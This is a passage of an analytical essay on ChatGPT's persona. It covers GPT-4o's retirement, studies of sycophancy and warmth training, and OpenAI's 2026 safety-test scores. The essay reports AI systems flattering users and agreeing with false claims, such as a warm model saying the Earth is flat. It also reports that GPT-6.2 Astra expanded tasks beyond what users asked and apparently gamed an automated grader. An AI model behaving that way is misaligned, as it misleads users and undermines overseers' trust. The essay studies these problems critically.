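On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in another memo to staff. OpenAI would postpone advertising, shopping and health projects to work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). Google had released its Gemini 3 models about two weeks earlier and said Gemini had 650 million monthly users.

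A week later, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, publicly called the alert "a way of forcing company focus" and said that many businesses do the same (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*). His account does not conflict with the reports of the memo, but it leaves out the part most relevant to ChatGPT's persona, Altman's call for better use of signals from users.

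The Wall Street Journal's sources said GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to such signals. According to the extracts published by ziyunli, early versions trained heavily on them showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. The signals had apparently made the model more likeable without making it much more capable. That would make them tempting to a company worried about losing users, and would explain why a more capable successor could still disappoint people.

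GPT-5.2 followed in December. OpenAI has said less about its persona than about GPT-5.1's, but it wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth had "directly shaped" both models (OpenAI, 2026). It listed improvements to personality, stronger support for creative work and more ways to customise answers. On 22 January 2026, the company changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational by default.

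Many of GPT-4o's admirers were still unsatisfied. They found GPT-5.2 colder, partly because added safeguards discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### The retirement and the 0.1%

On 29 January, a week after that prompt change, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that the newer models had the improvements people had asked for and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. Subscribers had 15 days to prepare, compared with the three months OpenAI had given them with GPT-5. This was arguably less than the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised.

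People protested again. During a live podcast on 6 February, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some users tried to build their own version through the developer interface, where GPT-4o remained available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 641 days after launching it. Four days later, it also removed the developer version that had tracked ChatGPT's latest GPT-4o.

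Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the 0.1% figure represented about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption is too low. If 800 million people used ChatGPT at least once a week, it must have had at least 114 million users on an average day (800 million divided by seven). If OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, the figure would be about 800,000. The company did not say which group it had counted.

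OpenAI seems to have included free users in the total, although they could not select GPT-4o. If 5% of users paid for a plan that offered the model, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. If 10% paid, it would be 1%. OpenAI did not publish the share of users on those plans.

Several other things could have lowered the figure. A daily count misses many people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week. It also excludes anyone who cancelled their subscription over the change and anyone who preferred GPT-4o but never reopened the menu after OpenAI changed the default. A fairer measure would be the share of eligible subscribers who chose GPT-4o at least once a month, along with how much they used it.

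Even 2% of subscribers would be a small minority, so the figure supports OpenAI's claim that most of its customers had moved on. But it reveals little about how much the remaining users depended on the model. OpenAI had treated a similarly small share, the 0.15% who showed signs of heightened attachment, as a serious safety concern.

### Adult choice or a reset default

OpenAI described its approach as "treating adults like adults." On this reading, it kept GPT-5 as the default, let users who knew they wanted GPT-4o return to it, and added presets for different tastes. Critics could reply that OpenAI launched a safer persona, backed down when attached users complained, and then brought the warmth back because it was worried about competitors. Looking at whom each change affected helps in judging between these readings.

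| Change | Date | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Return of GPT-4o | August 2025 | Paying users who selected it |
| Friendlier GPT-5 | August 2025 | Everyone on the default |
| Switching of sensitive chats | September 2025 | Users of any model, including GPT-4o |
| New presets | November 2025 | People who changed their settings |
| Warmer GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Everyone on the default |
| More conversational GPT-5.2 Instant | January 2026 | Everyone on its default |

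Letting adults choose is a reasonable defence of the presets and the return of GPT-4o, apart from the missing age check. It can't justify the other changes in tone, which affected people who had made no choice. Those changes fit the second reading better, because OpenAI could have kept the default cool and offered warmth only as an option, but it changed the default three times in about five months.

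The second reading also depends on a warmer default being less safe, but an assistant can be friendly and still notice that someone is in danger. In October, between the first two of these changes in tone, OpenAI released an update that it said made ChatGPT better at recognising distress and calming such conversations. The record clearly supports a narrower conclusion, that OpenAI accepted lower satisfaction in exchange for less flattery in August and began to make concessions on tone within days.

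### Whether presets solve the problem

Presets did not prevent the backlash. "Listener" was available the day GPT-5 launched, and "Friendly" was available when people protested GPT-4o's retirement. A preset changes how a model writes, but these users missed a particular model, including how it wrote fiction, remembered a joke and responded to bad news.

Presets also don't help people who never open the menu. Willison observed that many people had stayed on GPT-4o for a year simply because it was the default, even when better models were available. The "Nerdy" preset behind the goblin metaphors produced very few of ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI has not published how many people use any preset at all. Simo wrote that people often prefer a few simple options to many settings, and that most want one assistant that adapts its tone to the subject, such as being more empathetic about health and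 more direct in a search. If she is right, most of this adapting will have to happen in the default persona.

Users who do choose a preset may also choose one that is bad for them. A lonely person who is becoming dependent on ChatGPT has more reason than most to pick the warmest setting. OpenAI said its original four presets met its standard for avoiding sycophancy. That helps, but a short test of flattery does not measure dependence over several months.

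With GPT-5.1, OpenAI introduced another way to reach people who ignore the settings. When a user repeatedly asks for a certain tone, ChatGPT can offer to save that preference. This is convenient for someone who wants shorter answers, but if someone keeps asking for reassurance on a bad night, saving the preference could make that tone their everyday default.

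## Experiments on what users reward and what warmth costs

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people, and models trained to predict their preferences, can favour an answer that agrees with the user over one that is true. Yang, Zehr and colleagues write in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that later papers widely repeated, but rarely tested, the claim that training on such preferences causes sycophancy. Experiments published in 2026 have tested it, and others have measured whether a warmer manner makes a model less accurate. The results matter to a company that, like OpenAI after GPT-5, wants to add warmth without bringing back the flattery.

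### A kind answer that still says no

How warmly an assistant responds is separate from whether it agrees with what the user has said or done. Suppose someone writes, "My sister won't speak to me because I read her private messages aloud at dinner. I was only being honest. I was right, wasn't I?" An assistant could answer in four ways, by agreeing or disagreeing, with or without warmth.

| | Agrees | Disagrees |
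|---|---|---|
| Warm | "That must hurt so much. You were brave to be honest, and one day she'll see it." | "I'm sorry, that sounds like a lonely week. I don't think you were right to read them out, though. They were private, and I'd start with an apology." |
| Cold | "Yes. Honesty justified it." | "No. The messages were private. Apologise." |

Both answers that agree are sycophantic, including the curt one. The warm answer that disagrees is kind about the user's feelings without endorsing what they did.

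*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth and its agreement separately. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and it either shifted its position towards the participant's or kept a balanced one. Comparing only warm agreement with cold disagreement would have changed both things at once, so it couldn't have shown which of them people liked.

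### Flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the writer in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

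The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

Participants who received endorsement rated themselves 25% to 62% more "in the right" and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were smallest in the live chat. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Participants still rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

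One of the experiments with imagined quarrels varied both whether the response sounded warm and human-like or flat and machine-like, and whether it endorsed the user's position. The warm style had no detectable effect on how right people felt, their willingness to make amends or their wish to return. Endorsement affected all three, even in the machine-like style. This is the best evidence that people reward agreement itself, not just the friendly tone that often accompanies it. It also suggests that a company can't fix sycophancy by making an assistant sound less enthusiastic.

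The harm is clearest in the imagined quarrels, where outsiders had already judged the person to be at fault. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was to blame, so some participants who felt more in the right afterward may have been correct. The experiments also had no neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference could come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them overconfident.

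### The persona that users liked least

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an assistant's reliability with its popularity. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas, three from system prompts and a baseline with no persona instructions.

| Persona | Instructions | General knowledge | Correct after repeated challenges | Told both sides of a quarrel they were not at fault |
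|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Judge claims on their merits, and hold firm unless the user gives a good reason | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | None | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | Support the user and disagree very gently | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | Put agreement ahead of accuracy | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

All four had about the same amount of knowledge, but they differed greatly in how well they kept to a correct answer when a simulated user argued for a wrong one.

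In the first user study, 200 people each talked with one of the personas about three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective persona lowest. Although it had been instructed to be respectful, it scored 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

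However, neither sycophantic persona received significantly more approval from users than the baseline model, which already agreed with them a good deal.

It is less clear that the objective persona served people better. In the second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from a persona. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words to each draft, compared with 9 for the baseline, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. In the policy discussions, people's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of conversations with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline. The lower confidence might be healthy doubt, but this is hard to judge because the policy questions have no correct answers.

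The claim that users approved of the wrong assistant therefore rests on the accuracy tests, which no participant saw. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their prompts changed both tone and agreement, so participants may have disliked being contradicted, or only the objective persona's tone when it contradicted them. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the contradiction itself mattered.

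### People who notice flattery and people who value it

Many users recognise sycophancy on their own. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew to be bad. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot or reworded it to hide the answer they wanted. One user advised asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general, instead of saying that a banana had just made you feel ill.

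About 8% of the discussion was about custom instructions to reduce the flattery. Some people had learned to skip the compliments, and others had moved to a competitor.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour, and 10% expressed positive ones. A sizeable group defended the behaviour, including people dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem. The near tie doesn't show that the public is evenly divided, because the estimates rely on counting words from fixed lists and people who post on a ChatGPT forum are not typical users.

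Some users seem to have been defending warmth. A mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people that it had taken courage to seek support, which an assistant can say without endorsing anything false. Others valued agreement. When an article described someone going through a divorce who felt helped by a chatbot that never challenged her, one user replied that this was exactly what she needed. Noshin and colleagues suggest that such affirmation may have a therapeutic use under professional supervision, but a study of forum posts can't show whether these people got better.

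Flattery can also backfire when it is too obvious. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust if the chatbot was also very friendly, because the combination seemed inauthentic. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that endorsement raised people's trust in the chatbot's integrity much less when its style was warm than when it was neutral.

### Training a model to be warmer

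In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether making a model warmer has drawbacks even when nobody is training it to agree with users. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten conversations and compared each warm model with its original.

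The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for common falsehoods, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The increase was larger when users mentioned feeling sad (11.9 points) or stated a false belief (11 points). When a user who felt down wrote that they thought the Earth was flat, an original model corrected them, but a warm one sympathised and replied, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

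Some of the errors occurred when the user had offered no opinion to agree with. In one example from an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the user asks whether vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat. The warm Llama-70b said it was "so glad" to be asked and answered that many of them can.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

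- **General damage from training.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Shorter answers.** Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals. Allowing for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 6.99 points.
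- **Any retraining on these conversations.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

Asking for warmth in a system prompt also caused errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with training. In January 2026, OpenAI used a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. This may therefore have been less risky than retraining the model, but nobody has published a comparison.

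But the rewriting changed more than tone, because Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions asked GPT-4o to add "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and to validate users' feelings. A model trained on thousands of reassuring replies could easily learn to reassure people about their mistakes as well. Training on replies like the kind refusal about the sister's messages might have a different result. Ibrahim and colleagues propose examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, perhaps from skilled therapists, and say it is an open question whether they would work.

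### Evidence that warmth is not to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the decline comes from the conversations used for training. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained small models on either the original replies or warm versions of them. Llama-3.1-8B's score on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. A small DeepSeek-R1 model's mathematics score fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original replies and to 59% after training on the warm ones.

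This seems to contradict the cold-style experiment, in which training on similar conversations did little harm, but the two teams ran these controls on different models. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues used Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Small models may lose more from any retraining, as Llama-8b's drop on the knowledge test also suggests. If so, warmth could still explain most of the errors in larger models, which are closer to the ones companies ship.

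Shi and colleagues then trained warmth differently. They collected 4,803 questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and emotional support, and had GPT-4o answer all of them warmly. Each cell below shows the score before and after training.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Trivia | Medicine | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 74% | 66% → 66% | 59% → 59% | 50% → 27% |
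| Qwen3-8B | 82% → 80% | 54% → 51% | 66% → 68% | 31% → 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% → 73% | 49% → 49% | 68% → 66% | 68% → 55% |

These models became warmer with almost no loss of accuracy, so warmth doesn't have to make a model less knowledgeable. Accuracy held up partly because many of the training questions came from the same collections as the tests. But all three models became less honest on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to. That test is much closer to measuring sycophancy than a trivia quiz is.

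Matching the tone to the subject produced better honesty scores. In a second version, the answers were direct about mathematics, firm when users sought agreement, professional about medicine and warm only in emotional support. Llama's honesty score fell by 8 points instead of 23, and Qwen's rose by 20. Simo described a similar assistant, whose tone changes with the topic. But on a test of agreement with users' opinions, this version of Llama still gave a non-sycophantic answer only 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%.

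In a preliminary experiment with one small model, Shi and colleagues used empathy as a reward signal. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a training method that made every model tested both warmer and safer, with a modest loss on a knowledge test.

A company can probably build a warm assistant that is also accurate, but it has to train for both and test how the model responds to users who are wrong.

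### Where the agreement comes from

If users' preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, training models on those preferences should make them much more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues tested this by running three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using copies the developers had published from each stage of training. After training on example answers alone, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they would after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

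Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' votes. That is plausible for these open models, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation of the April 2025 update. The open models learned from fixed collections of comparisons, while OpenAI added a reward based on ratings from ChatGPT users to a model they already liked.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy at three points. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt.

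In votes from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard on which Meta had entered its special version of Llama 4, people chose the more agreeable answer 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8%. In the remaining votes, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap of 8.6 points is small, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, it widened to 23.4 points. In another dataset, which collected a range of values from people in five countries, people chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often. The preference for flattery therefore depends on who is voting and what they think they are judging.

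xAI has used AI graders to shape Grok's personality. To study such graders, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small Llama model on rules that emphasised each of 20 values and on rules that suppressed it. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when a value was emphasised and 36.9% when it was suppressed, and it was higher with emphasis for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked values likely to increase such agreement, and 20 random values had mixed effects.

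A stored user profile had the largest effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions designed to invite agreement, with or without a paragraph describing the person asking. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were apparently responding to what the user would like to hear. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

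The people were invented and the questions were designed to elicit flattery, so the figures don't show how often memory causes it in daily use. But they support OpenAI's 2025 observation that ChatGPT's memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

### What a demo or a short trial would miss

Warm models made the most extra errors with sad or mistaken users, and profiles matter most when the assistant knows who is asking. A presenter on stage is usually cheerful, asks sensible questions and has no mistaken belief to defend, so a warm but sycophantic assistant could get through a launch event without a bad answer. The audience would see the sycophancy only if the presenter insisted on something false several times and showed them the reply.

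A general-knowledge test wouldn't reveal it either, since Naveed and Fain's four personas scored within about a point of one another.

An A/B test on real conversations would measure users' approval, which is the wrong measure here. If a company had tested the objective persona against the baseline, users would have rated the baseline higher. If it had tested the hard-sycophantic persona against the baseline, the ratings would have been nearly tied, and the company could not have learned from them that the new persona gave up correct answers under pressure. A trial with millions of users could detect smaller differences than a study of 200 people, but it would still measure only approval.

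A better trial would vary warmth and agreement separately and ask people weeks later how the advice turned out. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Naveed and Fain followed their participants beyond the session. OpenAI and MIT's month-long trial measured loneliness and dependence, but not flattery.

None of these experiments can show why a company chose a particular persona. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products, but this doesn't show that any developer kept it for that reason. The experiment with grading rules for values such as supportiveness shows how a well-meaning team could make a model more sycophantic by accident. Many Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. One cited the old instruction to match the user's "vibe", but OpenAI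 said that instruction had not caused the April 2025 problem. Evidence of motive would have to come from inside a company, such as a record that managers knew one candidate flattered users more and chose it because those users came back.

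## Safety tests, tone updates and lawsuits up to late 2026

OpenAI's release notes list nine changes between January and October 2026 to the model or instructions behind ChatGPT's everyday answers. OpenAI presented seven of them at least partly as improvements in tone or style. Over the same months, it published safety scores for several of the resulting versions, including scores from long conversations with simulated users in distress. The published tests cover only part of the assistant that people use in the app.

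### What OpenAI has tested since GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a sycophancy rate but less information on emotional distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) states that the company was still working on better benchmarks for distress at the time. On 3 October it updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. It published the addendum on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update.

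For the addendum, OpenAI created two sets of tests. One checks for replies that break its rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT, and the other covers mental health. OpenAI used them to compare the October model with the 15 August default model. It had already begun responding to complaints about GPT-5's coldness by that date, so without scores for the 7 August launch version, the comparison can't show whether the first attempts at warmth made the model less safe.

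In November, OpenAI made both tests part of its standard pre-release review, starting with GPT-5.1. In December, it said GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier models on tests covering self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

Sycophancy is harder to track. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, has sections on disallowed content, mental health, health advice and factual errors, but none on sycophancy. The same is true of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT's everyday models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has a long section on alignment, with tests of whether the model deceives users about its code or about a broken search tool, but none of the headings in that section mentions sycophancy.

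OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately, as it promised in 2025. The Model Spec evaluation that Guo and Wolfe described also covers personality and tone. But the 2026 system cards don't show whether ChatGPT flatters people more or less than GPT-5 did. xAI had published the same sycophancy measure for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, which is how outsiders noticed that Grok 4.1 was more sycophantic.

A test of emotional reliance is a poor substitute for a test of sycophancy, because an assistant can encourage someone to see their friends and still praise their hopeless business plan.

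### How the long-conversation tests work

In their complaint, the Raine family accused OpenAI of testing GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. Whether the accusation also applies to GPT-5 and its successors depends on what counts as a conversation test.

Suppose a lonely user gradually comes to treat ChatGPT as their only friend. A single-prompt test might send the model one message, "You're the only one who listens to me," and score the reply. In a fixed conversation, researchers supply the first nine exchanges and score only the model's tenth reply, so the model's behavior can't change the earlier exchanges. In what OpenAI calls a dynamic test, a simulated user responds to whatever the model says, and OpenAI scores every reply. If the model's second reply is too affectionate, the simulated user may become more attached, and the model then has to respond to that attachment.

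In the May 2026 card, OpenAI contrasts the dynamic tests with its "prior static multi-turn methods" and explains that its standard tests score only the final response. The company had therefore tested more than single prompts before it introduced the dynamic tests. But the families' underlying complaint, that it had not properly tested how the assistant behaves as a relationship develops, is largely fair for GPT-5 at launch but no longer applies to the 2026 models. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI did not yet have its emotional reliance test, and by its own account its distress benchmarks needed work.

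The August card lists dynamic scores for six versions, which makes it the best public record of how ChatGPT's everyday models changed that year. Each score is the share of the model's replies that followed OpenAI's safety rules.

| Version | Released in 2026 | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 March | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
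| GPT-5.5 Instant, May revision | 28 May | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June revision | 24 June | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models handled badly, and the users in them push for a bad answer, so failures are much more frequent than in ordinary use.

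The scores can also look more reassuring than they are, because they count replies and not conversations. If a share *p* of replies follows the rules, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance that a conversation of 20 replies contains at least one violation is:

1 − *p*²⁰

For emotional reliance, the June revision's score of 98.9% implies about a 20% chance of at least one violation in a conversation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.1% implies about 55%. These estimates treat replies as independent, but a model that has started acting as a devoted companion will probably continue. Violations would then be concentrated in fewer conversations, with more in each. It would be useful for the cards to also report how many conversations contain at least one violation.

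OpenAI said the difference in emotional reliance between the June revision and Sol was not statistically significant. It did not say how many conversations it ran, so readers can't judge how large a decline the test could have missed.

The tests also measure only whether the model broke OpenAI's policy, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5*. A reply can comply with the policy and still be cold, unhelpful or slightly too eager to keep someone talking.

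Scores from different cards don't reliably show change over time, such as from GPT-5 to GPT-6. On a separate test of hateful content, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 in the May card and 1.000 in the August one. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change and that it reruns the latest versions of older models. Readers can still compare versions within one card.

### The prompt, memory and voice

OpenAI matched the August safety tests to everyday use in one respect, by running them at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of ChatGPT's use. But it left out the app's safeguards in order to measure the model's own behaviour, so users may be better protected than the scores suggest. For instance, ChatGPT can still switch models during a chat for safety reasons, although OpenAI ended most other automatic switching for subscribers in September 2026.

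The May and August cards describe the tests of long conversations without mentioning ChatGPT's system prompt, memory or voice, all of which affect the persona.

The January update to GPT-5.2 Instant changed only the system prompt, so a test run without that prompt could not have detected any effect of the update. xAI said that it had tested Grok 4.1 with the system prompt its users get.

Memory may be the most important omission from the testing of GPT-5.5 Instant, since personalisation was part of its launch pitch. For subscribers using ChatGPT on the web, the model drew more effectively on past chats, files and a connected Gmail account. OpenAI extended the improvements to other users from 9 June, with a smaller set of past chats for free users, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that user profiles made models more sycophantic, but nobody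 has published an equivalent figure for ChatGPT with a year of a user's conversations in memory. OpenAI could measure this effect by running the same simulated users with memory on and off.

The spoken persona now comes from a different model, GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI introduced on 8 July. It can listen and speak at the same time and makes interruptions feel more natural. In October, OpenAI released an updated version with new voices, including one called "Bubbie". The August card's scores are for Sol and Luna, so they don't measure whether GPT-Live-1 sounds intimate or keeps a lonely person talking.

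OpenAI has also used the same names for different versions of its models. In July it released GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In August it released different versions under the same names for ordinary chats, while the July versions stayed in its coding and work tools. OpenAI published a separate card for the August versions, which is good practice, but someone who looked up "GPT-5.6 Sol" could easily find results for the wrong version.

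### Nine updates

The release notes and cards together show what OpenAI advertised with each change and whether it published separate safety scores.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI advertised | Separate safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, through its system prompt | None in the May or August card |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone" | None in the May or August card |
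| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats and dead ends | Yes, but for the model's latest version |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer teaser phrases | None for before and after |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant, more natural and more personal | Card published the same day |
| 28 May | Easier to read and more natural in everyday conversation | Published on 6 August |
| 24 June | Better advice and more "tasteful" answers | Published on 6 August |
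| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, with more reliable facts and more focused answers | Card published the same day |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which mix text with visuals and interactive tools | Card published the same day |

OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January and, 19 days later in February, more measured. OpenAI didn't explain why in the notes. The second change may have been meant to correct the first, or the two may have been compatible, since a tone can be both conversational and measured. Scores from before and after each update would have helped to settle this, but the May card has only one set for GPT-5.2 Instant.

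When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May, it promised a "more natural conversational tone" and more enjoyable everyday use, but the figures it advertised were about accuracy. Axios reported that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in fields such as medicine and law, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged. Axios also noted that greater accuracy and personalisation could make people rely on ChatGPT more.

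The new model scored worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor. According to the August figures, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 1.3% to 3.5%. OpenAI called the decline statistically insignificant and said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during trials with real users. It promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

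The 28 May revision scored 98.8% on emotional reliance, reversing the earlier decline. OpenAI had advertised this revision as more natural in conversation, so at least on this test, a more natural manner did not bring more dependence. The differences are small enough that both the decline and the recovery could be due to chance.

The June revision made the largest improvement in the table, raising the self-harm score from 85.2% to 96.7%. OpenAI didn't mention this improvement in the announcement, which was mostly about advice, planning, shopping and formatting. The company published the score six weeks later, when it was replacing the model.

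OpenAI also promised that when users "push back on an answer," the revised model would adapt instead of repeating itself. That helps when someone has rejected a restaurant as too expensive, but it is sycophancy when the user is insisting on something false. The August card doesn't include a test with repeated challenges, like those in Naveed and Fain's study, to show whether the June revision also adapts to false claims.

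In August, the self-harm score fell from 96.7% to 90.1% for Sol, the GPT-5.6 model for subscribers. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant. It released the model anyway, after trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It again promised to investigate why its tests gave different results, in almost the same words as in May.

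OpenAI had better evidence for this decision than for releasing the flattering GPT-4o update, because the online trials in August checked for bad replies, whereas the A/B test in April 2025 measured how much people liked the model. But dangerous conversations are rare, and a short trial may contain too few of them to reveal a change, which is partly why the adversarial test exists. OpenAI did not publish the trial's size or the smallest increase it could have detected.

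OpenAI commented only on Sol's decline in this test, but the score for Luna, the new default for free users, also fell, to 91.1%. Both models still did better than GPT-5.5 Instant did in May.

The August card was also the first to include tests for users under 18. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. Sol scored 92.1% on emotional reliance in these tests, compared with 93.7% for the June revision, a difference OpenAI did not consider significant. Its score on eating disorders rose from 63.5% to 80.8%.

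For the October release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added a test called MentalHealthBench to the dynamic tests. OpenAI advertised the release for its interactive charts, calculators and games, and did not promise a new tone in the announcement.

### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, Altman wrote that they could do "amazing things," but that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with." He promised to make this a priority in later releases. In April 2025, by contrast, he had presented GPT-4o's improved personality as a selling point.

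Mowshowitz (2026) collected responses to Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, published ten days after the system card. Some people liked the model, but most of those he had heard from did not. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but then struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it tends to expand tasks beyond what the user asked for. It also seems to him very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly.

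Astra's critics complained that it missed what they meant, whereas users had found GPT-4o too eager to please them. Mowshowitz suspects, based on Astra's behaviour, that it learned to satisfy an automated grader. If he is right, the two problems could have a similar origin, since GPT-4o learned to win users' approval. But a model can misread instructions for many other reasons.

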